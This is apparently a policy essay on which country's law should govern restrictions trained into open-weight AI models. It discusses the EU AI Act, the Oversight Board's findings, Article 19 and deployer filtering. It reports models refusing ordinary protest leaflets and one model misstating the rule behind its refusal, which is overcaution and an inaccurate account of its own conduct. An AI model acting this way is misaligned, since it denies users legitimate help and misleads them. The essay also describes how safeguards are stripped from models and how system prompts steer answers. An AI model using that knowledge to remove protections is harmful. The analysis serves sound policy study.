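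The systemic-risk duties may also lead developers to train refusals into their models. The EU's code of practice for these models names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer might respond by training the model not to help with a biological weapon, and users in Brisbane would get the same refusal. This causes little problem, because Australia also wants to stop people from building biological weapons. Harmful manipulation is closer to politics, and governments are less likely to agree on where it begins.

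### A copyright rule for training done abroad

The copyright duty reaches furthest into what developers do outside Europe. EU law generally allows people to copy material for computer analysis, including AI training, if they have lawful access to it. But the copyright owner can opt out, for example by adding a machine-readable instruction to a website.

Copyright is normally territorial. If a company in Hangzhou copies a Madrid newspaper's website onto its own servers there, Spanish copyright law would not ordinarily govern the copying. Article 53 of the AI Act avoids this problem by requiring anyone who places a model on the EU market to have a policy for finding and respecting copyright holders' opt-outs. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that this applies wherever the model was trained, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by using lower copyright standards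 elsewhere.

This is similar to the rule for cars, where the importing market sets a condition and the manufacturer meets it at a factory abroad. It is more contentious because a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and a developer could argue that EU copyright law doesn't apply to copying in China.

The duty also affects people outside the EU. Japan's copyright law allows most copying for AI training, but if a developer leaves out the Madrid newspaper to satisfy the EU and publishes one set of weights, its users in Tokyo also get a model with slightly less information about Madrid. Critics of the home-law view complain that one market's rule changes the model for everybody, and that happens here too, although the result is a gap in information rather than a refusal or a slant.

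The Commission accepts that developers can't always undo past training. A company that placed a model on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. It does not have to retrain the model if that is impossible or disproportionately difficult, but it must disclose and justify this.

### Two rulings on worldwide removal

The AI Act doesn't settle what should happen when a country's content rule can't be confined to that country. The Court of Justice considered that question for websites in two 2019 rulings.

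*Google v CNIL* concerned people's right to ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, had ordered Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them from its European versions and offered to hide them from anyone whose internet address placed them in the affected person's country. CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000.

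The Court held that EU law does not require worldwide removal. Many other countries don't recognise the right, or balance privacy against access to information differently, and nothing showed that the EU's legislators had meant to apply their own balance outside the EU. Google had to remove the links from the versions for all the member states and, where necessary, take measures that prevented, or at least seriously discouraged, people in the EU from finding them. But the Court added that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal, so a national authority could still order it after weighing the rights involved.

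In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, a user shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then a leading Austrian Green politician, and called her a "corrupt oaf", among other things. Austrian courts found the post unlawful, and Facebook blocked it in Austria. The Court of Justice told the Austrian Supreme Court that the directive on electronic commerce does not stop a national court from ordering removal worldwide, provided the order respects international law. A court may also order the removal of identical posts, and of posts with essentially the same message, as long as the company does not have to assess each one independently.

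The Google ruling is a good argument against building a European content rule into published weights. The Court treated a measure that stops at the Union's borders as normal, and accepted one that determined users can get around. A host can meet that standard with a filter for its European users. Training the rule into the weights goes much further, because the restriction then applies in countries whose own balance between privacy and freedom of information the Court declined to replace.

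The Facebook ruling leaves more room for a worldwide restriction, but only a narrow one. A national court can order the removal of a text it has examined, along with close variants that software can find. A model trained not to insult a politician has to distinguish insults from fair criticism in response to requests that no court has seen. That is much closer to the independent assessment that the Court would not require of Facebook.

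Neither case involved a language model, so a later court could treat weights differently. Both companies could also restore what they had removed if the law changed or a court reversed its order. A developer can't do this for copies people have already downloaded, which is, if anything, a reason for more caution with weights.

### Excluding whole regions

A developer who does not want to follow a region's law can refuse to license the model there. Meta started doing this in 2024 with its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that the company blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta still planned to release the models in the United Kingdom, although British data protection law is similar to the EU's.

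Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to its multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta published, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal. The licence therefore wouldn't permit the German host in the Brisbane example to run Llama 4 Maverick, the model that refused the leaflets in the Oversight Board's test.

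But the exclusion has exceptions. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on the models and sell it to customers in the EU, and developers in its EU office may even do the work. An American cloud company could therefore offer Llama 4 to the same German customers that the German host has to turn away. The clause burdens European businesses but doesn't keep the model's answers out of Europe.

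Meta's exclusion of the European Union may not protect it from the AI Act. The Commission requires a developer to exclude both distribution and use on the Union market, including use inside other companies' products. Meta expressly allows such products, so it would struggle to argue that its exclusion is clear and unequivocal.

The Chinese company Tencent has used a broader exclusion for some of its Hunyuan models. The September 2025 licence for its image generator, HunyuanImage 3.0, states that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). The January 2025 licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which makes three-dimensional objects, contains the same sentence. The EU and South Korea had passed general AI laws by September 2025, but the UK had not, so AI laws alone don't explain the list.

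Both companies have since published models without such clauses. Tencent released its language model Hy3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits. On the model's discussion page, a user in the EU thanked Tencent for listening to feedback and removing the block. Meta used the same licence in August 2026 for Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model that people can run on their own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The older terms still apply to Llama 4 and to the Hunyuan models released under them. The newer releases suggest that developers may be willing to accept European duties to get European users, at least while the open-source exemption keeps those duties light.

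Excluding a region in a model's licence does not stop a person in Munich from downloading a copy that somebody else has uploaded, and it doesn't change what the model refuses. It mainly moves legal responsibility from the developer to whoever brings the model into the region, much as the importer of a foreign toy may have to answer for its safety. Exclusion can also leave people worse off. A developer may hesitate to give up the EU's 450 million inhabitants, but it could exclude a small country with little loss to itself.

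### Two hundred countries

The main practical objection is that a developer publishes weights once, but people may use them in about two hundred countries. Few companies could study that many legal systems, and none could keep up with every change in them. A developer who tried would probably end up with a single set of restrictions that blocks whatever any country forbids. The model would then refuse to help the organiser in Brisbane with her leaflet because of Thai law, which is the result this view is meant to prevent.

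Defenders can reply that a developer should have to follow only the law of the markets it targets. European courts use this idea to decide when consumers can sue a foreign trader in their own country. In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the Court of Justice held that a trader does not direct its business at a country merely because people there can open its website. Courts look for other signs, such as a foreign currency, a telephone number with an international code, or paid advertising aimed at people in that country.

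For an open-weight model, the signs might include local partners or paid support. Tencent has announced that it is working with Cafe24 in South Korea and Metelix in Japan to offer Hy3 through their platforms, so it would have little reason to complain if those countries expected it to follow their laws. But a student's download of Hy3 in Bolivia would not make Tencent answerable to Bolivian law.

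This would reduce the number of legal systems a developer must follow from two hundred to a manageable number, but the EU's approach is stricter. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who supplies a model outside the EU without explicitly excluding the EU market can still become a provider when someone else brings the model there. If every country copied this rule, developers would have to name each country they wanted to avoid.

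Targeting is also harder to recognise with models than with hotels. A hotel with a website in Thai is clearly looking for Thai guests. Thai is one of the 12 languages Llama 4 supports, but Meta might have included it simply because it had enough Thai text to train on.

Even a fair test for targeting would leave a problem, because every country gets the same weights. Suppose a developer targets only Australia and Thailand. If the weights must comply with both countries' laws wherever they run, the model has to refuse the leaflet in Brisbane as well as in Bangkok. The developer can avoid this by leaving Thailand's rule out of the weights and having hosts in Thailand add it, or by telling the model which country it is serving, if the model reliably acts on that information. The second view is therefore plausible as an account of whose law should govern an answer, but it is a poor guide to what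 a developer should train into shared weights.

The best argument for following local law, that people can influence it, is also weaker in Thailand. In 2023 the Move Forward Party won the most seats in the country's general election after promising to amend Article 112, the lèse-majesté law. The following year the Constitutional Court dissolved the party because of that campaign. A model that follows local law would refuse to write the leaflet for the user in Bangkok even if that user had voted for the party to change Article 112.

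## The case for an international human rights standard

Under the third view, a developer leaves a restriction out of the weights if international human rights law would not allow any government to impose it, regardless of which country wants it or where the user lives. The organiser in Brisbane and the voter in Bangkok would therefore both get their leaflets.

In its July 2026 report, the Oversight Board argues that laws punishing criticism of a government are incompatible with human rights law, and that a model that reflects them restricts people in countries that never passed them. The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy". The argument applies whether or not anyone intended the restriction, because the organiser in Brisbane doesn't get her leaflet in either case. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a member of the Board, suggests that inadequate checks by developers could explain many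 of the refusals without any deliberate censorship.

### The test in Article 19

The Board's main legal source is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds the states that have joined it. Article 19 allows no exceptions to the right to hold opinions. It also protects the right to seek, receive and pass on information and ideas "regardless of frontiers", but lets governments restrict this right under certain conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts who monitor how states apply the treaty, explains these conditions in its *General comment No. 34* (2011).

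The first condition is legality. The restriction must be in a law that the public can read, and the law must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids. It must not give officials unlimited discretion.

The law must also have a legitimate aim. The only aims Article 19 allows are respect for the rights or reputations of others and the protection of national security, public order, public health or public morals.

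Finally, the restriction must be necessary. It has to achieve its aim, restrict speech no more than the aim requires, and be proportionate to what it protects. The government must show a "direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The government can't ask the Committee to defer to its view of what its society needs.

Thailand's lèse-majesté law meets some of these conditions. It is a published statute, though people may struggle to tell criticism from insult. Thailand could also name a legitimate aim, such as protecting the king's reputation or national security.

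Thailand's Article 112 fails the necessity test. It is hard to see how a leaflet of objections to the king poses a direct and immediate threat to Thailand, especially when it is handed out in Brisbane. The Committee holds that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism, that insulting a public figure isn't enough to justify a penalty, and that the law should not punish an insult more severely just because of who the target is. It also holds that prison is never an appropriate penalty for defamation, while Article 112 carries a minimum sentence of three years.

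The Board goes slightly further than the Committee by calling laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with the Covenant. The Committee only "expresses concern" about lèse-majesté laws as a class, so a mild law that fined people for deliberate lies about a monarch might still be compatible with the Covenant. A leaflet calling for violence against the king would also go beyond criticism, and the Board has held that social media companies should remove posts that incite violence.

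The test gives the same result for Bangkok, at least for the weights. A company hosting the model in Thailand would still have to obey Thai law and could add a filter. A user there also risks prison, which is a good reason for the model to warn her about Article 112, but the decision to take that risk is hers.

### A harder case: Holocaust denial

Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but not in the United States. Suppose a German developer trains its model to refuse to write a pamphlet claiming that the Nazis had no gas chambers. General comment No. 34 at first seems to conflict with the German law, because it rejects both laws that penalise opinions about historical facts and any general ban on "an incorrect interpretation of past events".

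But the Committee cites its 1996 decision in *Faurisson v France* for this, and there it sided with the government. France had convicted Robert Faurisson, a former literature professor, for denying in an interview that the Nazis used gas chambers to exterminate Jews. The Committee accepted that the French law might violate the Covenant in other circumstances, but it found no violation in this case because Faurisson's statements could strengthen antisemitic feeling and the conviction protected Jewish people's right to live without fear of it.

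The Committee therefore seems to object to a general ban on historical error, but not to every punishment of a denier. A built-in refusal to write a pamphlet that stirs up hatred of Jews would probably pass the test, but a refusal to explain deniers' claims to a teacher preparing a lesson would not, because it protects nobody. Many requests fall between these two, and a model can't reliably judge their purpose.

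The German developer can more simply argue that the pamphlet is false. Article 19 limits what governments may forbid, and doesn't oblige a company to write everything a government may not ban. But a developer could also cite this lack of obligation to defend refusing to write the Thai leaflet, and claim that it prefers to stay out of protests.

The Board's evidence counts most against developers whose models treat rulers differently, as Llama 4 Maverick did when it wrote flyers against Trump and Charles III but not against the Thai king. A developer could remove that difference by refusing every protest flyer, and nobody could accuse it of applying Thai law abroad. The Board would still object, because it considers that any refusal to help with political expression may limit people's rights. Even so, the Article 19 test is more useful for identifying restrictions a developer should remove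 than for establishing what a model must write when asked.

### What the United Nations expects of companies

The Covenant binds states, so for companies the Board uses the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under these principles, every business should respect internationally recognised human rights wherever it operates, beyond what national law requires.

Under Principle 19, a company's responsibility depends on how it is involved in a harm. A company that causes the harm should stop. A company that is only linked to it through a business partner should use whatever leverage it has over that partner. The Board cites this principle for linked harm, which occurs when a developer's customers build products that repeat the model's refusals. But a developer that trained the restriction into the weights has caused the harm, or at least contributed to it.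 This distinction matters for open-weight models because a developer has little leverage over strangers who download the weights but full control over what it trains.

Under Principle 23, companies should obey all applicable laws and "seek ways to honour" human rights when the two conflict. If local conditions make it impossible to respect human rights fully, a company should respect them as far as it can and be able to demonstrate its efforts.

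Under Principle 24, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to repair if it delayed. Refusals in published weights are a good example of the second kind, so a developer needs to find them before release.

### What the Board asks of developers

The Board turns these principles into several recommendations. A developer that only publishes weights could carry out most of them.

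| Recommendation | Developer that only publishes weights | Company that hosts its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy on government demands that conflict with human rights | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose government requests that affect the model's answers, and the company's responses | Yes | Yes |
| Check for human rights problems at each stage, from choosing data to dealing with users | Only up to release | Yes |
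| Tell users when a restriction affects an answer, and name the country and the rule | Only through the model's own answers | Yes, if the company knows the cause |
| Document restrictions for customers who build on the model | Yes | Yes |

The checks before release could start with the Board's method of making the same request about different rulers. The Board was able to test only finished models, but a developer can repeat the test after pretraining and after each round of post-training to see when a difference appears, then look for the cause in the data from that stage.

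Telling users which rule blocked something is the hardest recommendation to carry out with open weights, because a refusal that comes from the weights leaves no record of the rule behind it. An online service can record the rule and tell the user. Meta started doing this for removed posts in 2024, after the Board recommended that it tell users when a government had requested the removal.

A developer could train the model to name the law behind a refusal, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong. In the Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about President Erdoğan and cited a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote every flyer requested about Donald Trump and Charles III.

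Documentation is therefore more useful, because it lets the German host warn its customers, retrain the model or choose another. But if the host ignores the document, the organiser in Brisbane learns nothing.

Public information about government requests is scarce. The Board asked 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom whether they had asked AI companies for users' prompts or for changes to a model's answers. Another Board member, Asare-Kyei (2026), reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that none supplied the information. Most replied that they had no such information or no relevant policy, which may be true. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding some of it, and India's Election Commission cited trade secrets. The Board chose countries with workable freedom of information procedures,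 so the exercise provides no evidence about China.

Companies disclose slightly more. According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI publish the number of government requests they receive for user data, and OpenAI also publishes a policy on requests to remove or restrict content. Data requests hardly matter for a developer that only publishes weights, because it never sees what users type.

### The precedent of the Global Network Initiative

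Internet companies have already tried to follow a human rights standard while doing business under restrictive laws. In 2008 a group of companies, investors, academics and civil society organisations founded the Global Network Initiative to help such companies do so. An older membership list includes Google, Microsoft and Facebook, but no Chinese company.

The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* tell members what to do when a government demands that they remove or restrict content. Members should insist that the government follow its own legal procedures, and ask for a written demand that explains its legal basis and names the responsible official. They should interpret the demand narrowly, challenge it in court in suitable cases, and tell users why they blocked content and on whose authority. Independent assessors review each member every two years.

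Members should also interpret a government's jurisdiction narrowly where free expression is at stake. This suggests leaving Thailand's rule out of the weights and letting Thai hosts add it.

The Initiative extended its approach to AI in October 2025, when its *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* asked AI companies to assess government demands for legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality. But this procedure starts only when a government makes a demand. A Chinese developer that trains its model to pass the national standard's tests may never receive a demand about a particular answer, and no official asked for a restriction that a model picked up from its training text. For these cases, the Board's checks during training are more useful than a policy on demands.

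The Initiative also lacks strong sanctions. Its board decides whether a member is making good-faith efforts and keeps individual assessments confidential, so outsiders can learn that a company is a member but not how it handled a particular demand.

### A standard without a court

Nobody in Brisbane could sue a developer for ignoring the United Nations principles. The principles expressly create no new obligations under international law, and their official commentary separates a company's responsibility to respect human rights from its legal liability. This is a serious weakness if the standard is meant to be enforced, but it doesn't make the standard wrong. Developers have to choose what to train even where no law decides for them. Governments could also give the standard some force by, for instance, buying only models whose developers disclose political restrictions.

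States have not all accepted the same obligations. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it with a reservation (a statement excluding part of a treaty) that rejects any duty under Article 20 to restrict speech protected by the US Constitution. Australia reserved the right not to pass further laws under the same article. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts reservations to particular elements of freedom of expression, though not to the right as a whole. Supporters can answer that a company's responsibility under the UN principles doesn't depend on what its home state has ratified. That is a fair reading of the principles, although it means expecting a Chinese company to follow a treaty that its own government has not ratified.

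Article 20 creates a different difficulty because it requires states to prohibit some speech. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the two prohibited kinds as "propaganda for war" and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. A developer who follows the Covenant can therefore defend a built-in refusal to write a call for attacks on an ethnic minority. Propaganda for war is harder to define, since one government may apply the phrase to an essay supporting a military intervention while another treats the same essay as ordinary debate. The Committee requires these prohibitions to pass the Article 19 test too, which should rule out the broadest prohibitions.

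American and European courts also disagree about hateful speech. Since *Brandenburg v Ohio* (1969), American governments have been able to punish a call for lawbreaking only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The European Court of Human Rights lets governments restrict more speech. In *Pastörs v Germany* (2019), it found that Germany had not violated a regional politician's freedom of expression by convicting him over a speech denying the Holocaust. A developer in Berlin and another in San Francisco could train their models to follow opposite rules on Holocaust denial, and each could cite a respected court. The Committee's interpretations carry weight but bind neither developer.

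There is much less disagreement about criticism of rulers. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, Calvert (2026) argues that free-speech advocates should take the Board's findings seriously. He contrasts the Board's data with the largely hypothetical examples behind the US Federal Trade Commission's worries about ideological distortion in AI answers. The standard is most convincing if developers apply it to criticism of rulers and accept that it won't settle every dispute about hate speech. It would then cover the leaflet about the Thai king and questions about the Chinese government, but not the Holocaust pamphlet.

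### When home law gets in the way

A company that follows the standard may break the law at home. The usual advice is to obey the law while protecting people's rights as far as possible. The Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* acknowledges that a government may block a member's service, or that the member may decide to leave the country. BIICL, a British research institute for international law, adds other options, including a court challenge, delayed compliance and "responsible non-compliance". These options suit an American company deciding whether to stay in Thailand, but a company in Hangzhou can't easily leave China or defy its regulator.

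However, home law, such as China's Interim Measures, may require fewer restrictions in exported weights than developers build in. If a company has a choice, following the human rights standard means training a second version without the political refusals, or at least documenting them.

Either step could still annoy the regulator. Under the UN principles, a company facing such pressure need respect human rights only as far as circumstances permit. But the company is usually the first to judge what its circumstances permit, so it could change nothing and still claim to have done all it could.

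## The case for leaving restrictions to whoever deploys the model

The fourth view leaves local rules to the deployer. Its appeal is that a developer who builds in no political restrictions never has to decide which country's restrictions to use. The published model would write the leaflet about the king of Thailand for anyone who asked. A host in Bangkok would block the request because Thai law requires it to, and a host in Germany would have no reason to.

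Supporters disagree about whether the weights should contain any restrictions. Some would leave out every restriction that exists to satisfy a law. Others would keep a few shared restrictions against the gravest harms, such as child sexual abuse and mass-casualty weapons, and let deployers add the rest.

### Why the deployer is better placed

A deployer usually knows who will use a model, while the developer doesn't. A company that makes a homework app for ten-year-olds in Jakarta knows its users' ages, what they need the app for and which country's law applies. It may want the model to avoid subjects that a historian in Berlin has to discuss. The same built-in restrictions can't suit both uses, but each deployer can add its own rules to the same weights.

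A deployer can also correct its mistakes. If a court strikes down a speech law, the deployer can remove the corresponding filter the same day.

In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his site dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues for the general principle that when AI causes harm, responsibility should fall on the people who controlled the relevant choices. The developer controls training, testing and release. A company that builds a product on the model controls which data and tools it can reach, and when a person has to approve its actions. Users control deliberate misuse. Drupal already works this way. If someone copies its code to run a fraudulent website, the site's owner is responsible for the fraud, but the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles a security flaw in the code.

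Buytaert writes about dangerous uses of AI, but his principle also covers political refusals. A developer that trains a model not to criticise a king controls that choice, so it is responsible when the organiser in Brisbane doesn't get her leaflet. If the developer leaves the rule out and a host in Bangkok adds it, the host is responsible, but it is at least bound by the law it is applying.

In practice, leaving restrictions to the deployer gives supporters of local law most of what they want without applying Thailand's rule in Australia. A German host with customers in fifty countries still has to consider fifty legal systems, but it chose those customers and can usually tell where they are.

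Leaving restrictions to deployers does nothing to stop them from restricting too much. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the research group China Media Project, points to local companies in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that adapted Chinese models in ways that censored human rights content or promoted narrow definitions of rights. A supporter of the human rights standard would object to this wherever it happened, but someone who would leave restrictions to deployers has to treat it as a dispute between those companies, their governments and their users.

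### A shared core or nothing at all

The argument for building in no restrictions is that weights are a tool, and the law should deal with the people who use them. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, came close to this approach when it commissioned a version of a model by the French developer Mistral with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026). Venice.ai also offers well-known models that do refuse some requests, so this is better evidence of demand for models that rarely refuse than of a worked-out position on whose law should apply.

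The shared core of restrictions is easier to defend because countries hardly disagree about it. Nearly every state has joined the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and no government openly defends the sexual abuse of children. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help with these things isn't forcing one country's values on another, so the question of whose law to follow barely arises. This is also where leaving everything to the deployer is most dangerous, because nobody can recall the weights after release. Buytaert himself would let a government block a model's release if the model made mass-casualty or similar harm much easier and blocking it would reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

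Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses and modifies AI models, sells something close to the shared core. In *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), it announced versions of two Chinese models without their political restrictions but with their refusals of harmful requests intact, as measured on its own private benchmark. For an earlier model, described in *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025), it published the test questions and code, so outsiders could check whether that model had lost the restrictions and kept the refusals. The newer models lost little general ability. On most tests, the modified GLM 5.1 scored within three points of the original, and its largest reported loss was from 42 to 38 on TerminalBench.

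MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, takes a similar position on policy. He argues that developers should build in protections against serious risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI, even though people can remove those protections. He also argues that the United States and China could cooperate wherever their common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical".

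That list already differs from the one at the start of this section, and such disagreement is the proposal's main weakness. Cyberattacks are a doubtful candidate because defending a network takes much of the same knowledge as attacking one. Germany might propose adding Holocaust denial and China might propose separatism, each sincerely regarding it as grave. The core stays small only if every restriction needs nearly universal agreement, and no institution currently decides whether a restriction has it, so developers would have to judge for themselves.

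### Modified models before and after

Chinese developers are unlikely to stop building in political restrictions soon, so for now this view depends on deployers being able to change the models they import. Companies have been trying to make such changes since at least February 2025, when the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a modified version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity promised "unbiased, accurate and factual information".

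China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Perplexity's free version handled most contentious subjects with more nuance in English, but that its answers in Chinese had hardly changed. When asked about Taiwan in Chinese, it still replied that the island had belonged to China "since ancient times".

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with a compressed copy that stored each weight less precisely to save computing power. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the uncompressed model refused none. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model during development but was serving the compressed one to customers. It fixed this by 8 April 2025. The mistake may partly explain what China Media Project saw in March, and it shows that a deployer has to test the exact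 copy it runs.

Interpretic AI released a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October 2026. It asked both versions 145 political questions in Chinese, 113 of them sensitive, and used another language model to classify whether the answers were censored. That model labelled 98 of the original's answers to the sensitive questions as censored (86.7%), compared with four of the modified version's (3.5%).

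These results deserve some caution. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) points out that Interpretic AI doesn't name the model it used as a judge or say whether a person checked any of that model's decisions. Interpretic AI tested the political questions only in Chinese, and it warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily a correct one. The company also has an interest in the result because it publishes the modified model. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

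A week later, another company, Nous Research, published a more detailed test of the same Chinese model. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the company retrained to "reinforce Western values". Nous wrote 803 prompts on subjects such as democracy, surveillance and freedom of expression, and listed two to four facts that a good answer to each should contain. A language model then graded the answers without being told which model had written them, and had to quote a phrase as evidence whenever it recorded propaganda.

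The original model adopted the Chinese state's account in 22% of its answers. Arete-27B did so in 0.9%, close to the 0.3% to 0.6% range of five American and European models. Its average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of five, but it still left out many of the facts that Nous Research was looking for.

Nous Research also promotes its own product, but it published the prompts, the source articles and the grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test. A bigger limitation is that the test counts only answers that follow the Chinese government's position. If the retraining had taught the model to repeat the US government's position instead, the propaganda score would have been the same. A German host that wants neutral answers can't assume that a model with "Western values" will provide them.

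An independent test shows that a model can stop refusing questions without changing its position. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared another Qwen model with an "uncensored" version made by someone else. The uncensored version no longer refused any questions about the Chinese government's violent suppression of the 1989 protests, but it still used official Chinese names for the events in its own voice. It also still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, whether asked in English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, has a political interest in the subject but not a commercial one.

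Ko then added a four-sentence system prompt, and the uncensored model now scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taiwan's). This is encouraging for deployers, who can write a system prompt without retraining the model, but slightly alarming because they could presumably push the answers in another direction just as easily.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 can be changed but is not a "thin detachable mask" over a neutral model. The measurements show that companies can remove most refusals, but slanted answers survive more often. A test that counts only refusals will miss those answers.

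### Regional models built on Chinese weights

Governments and companies outside China and the West have their own reasons to adapt imported models. Singapore's digital minister has argued that Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of Southeast Asia. Chinese open-weight models give local developers a cheap starting point. Colville and colleagues studied two companies that used them.

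Abeja, a Japanese company with government grants worth 100 million yen, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it wrote, "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." When a question used only the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the model acknowledged Japan's control of them. When the question also included the Chinese name, it claimed they had always been Chinese.

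Zetrix AI, a Malaysian company, built NurAI on DeepSeek's V3 for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia. It drew on the work of Islamic scholars from Southeast Asia and lets users choose settings for Malaysian, Indonesian or international audiences. A local company adding local rules to a foreign model is close to what supporters of this view hope for. But NurAI could apparently fall back on DeepSeek's original answers when asked questions in Chinese, or sensitive questions with typing errors.

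Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and models that others had built on them, and found none completely free of official Chinese messaging. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence operations, paid for the report. The findings show that restrictions can survive local adaptation, but not how often, because the researchers asked each question just three times and interpreted the answers themselves. The researchers suggest that the cost of thorough retraining discourages companies from attempting it. For example, a Japanese company that wants an assistant for factories has little commercial reason to pay to change what the assistant writes about Xinjiang.

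### When a modifier becomes responsible under EU law

A German host that modifies a Chinese model almost certainly won't take over its developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the law firm Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's guidelines, explains that somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. The Commission assumes a change is significant when it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

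If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

Arete-27B shows how high the limit is. Nous Research retrained the model on 52.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Razzaq's *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (2026). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through that text with 27 billion parameters takes roughly 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even the lower substitute limit is about 3,900 times higher. Nous Research may have gone through the text more than once, but it would have needed thousands of passes to reach the limit.

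This rule makes the view practical, because a small company can correct a model's answers about Taiwan without having to write a copyright policy for text it never collected. But the rule measures the computing a change requires rather than its consequences. Removing a model's protections against helping with weapons may also take very little computing, yet it could change the model's risks far more than correcting its politics would. The Commission might still treat such a change as significant, because it uses computing only as an indicator of significance.

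Licences and contracts also leave the deployer with much of the risk and work. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that the developer of a downloaded model may not promise to cover the customer's losses (an indemnity) if the model produces harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory text. A company that runs the model itself also has to secure it, monitor its use and add safeguards against inappropriate content. It can pay a hosting company to do some of this, but then depends on that company's choices.

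Some licences restrict what deployers may do with a model, so a company that wants to remove a political restriction should first check that its licence allows it to modify the weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses, have been gaining download share from models with more open licences. Such a policy lets developers forbid weapons work without training the model to refuse it. The EU's open-source exemption permits proportionate safety terms of this kind. But a contract won't deter somebody who is planning a massacre, so it can't replace the shared core.

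### Protections that anyone can remove

The main objection to this view is that the same freedom that lets a German host remove political censorship, such as a refusal to discuss Taiwan, also lets someone else remove a refusal to help with a biological weapon.

People already remove models' built-in restrictions on a large scale. 10a Labs identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. Others had repackaged these models 8,164 times, mostly so that they would run on ordinary computers. These copies remain available if the original disappears. The share based on Chinese models rose from 1% at the start of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025.

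10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These counts don't measure the damage done, but Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

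Supporters can reply that people will remove safeguards whatever developers decide about politics. Leaving out a rule on Taiwan doesn't make a model's weapons safeguards any easier to remove, and it may reduce demand for uncensored versions. Ko notes that these versions are popular partly because people expect them to be free of political censorship. If the original model won't give a teacher in Taipei a straight answer about 1989, she may download an uncensored version that has also lost its protections against serious harm.

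MacCarthy adds that a protection can be worth having even if determined people can get around it. He compares open weights to guns, which many governments ban although some criminals still obtain them. Most people get models from large repositories or run them on rented servers, and a government can regulate the companies that provide these services. The repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted make this harder than he suggests, but regulation would still keep casual users away from the most dangerous versions.

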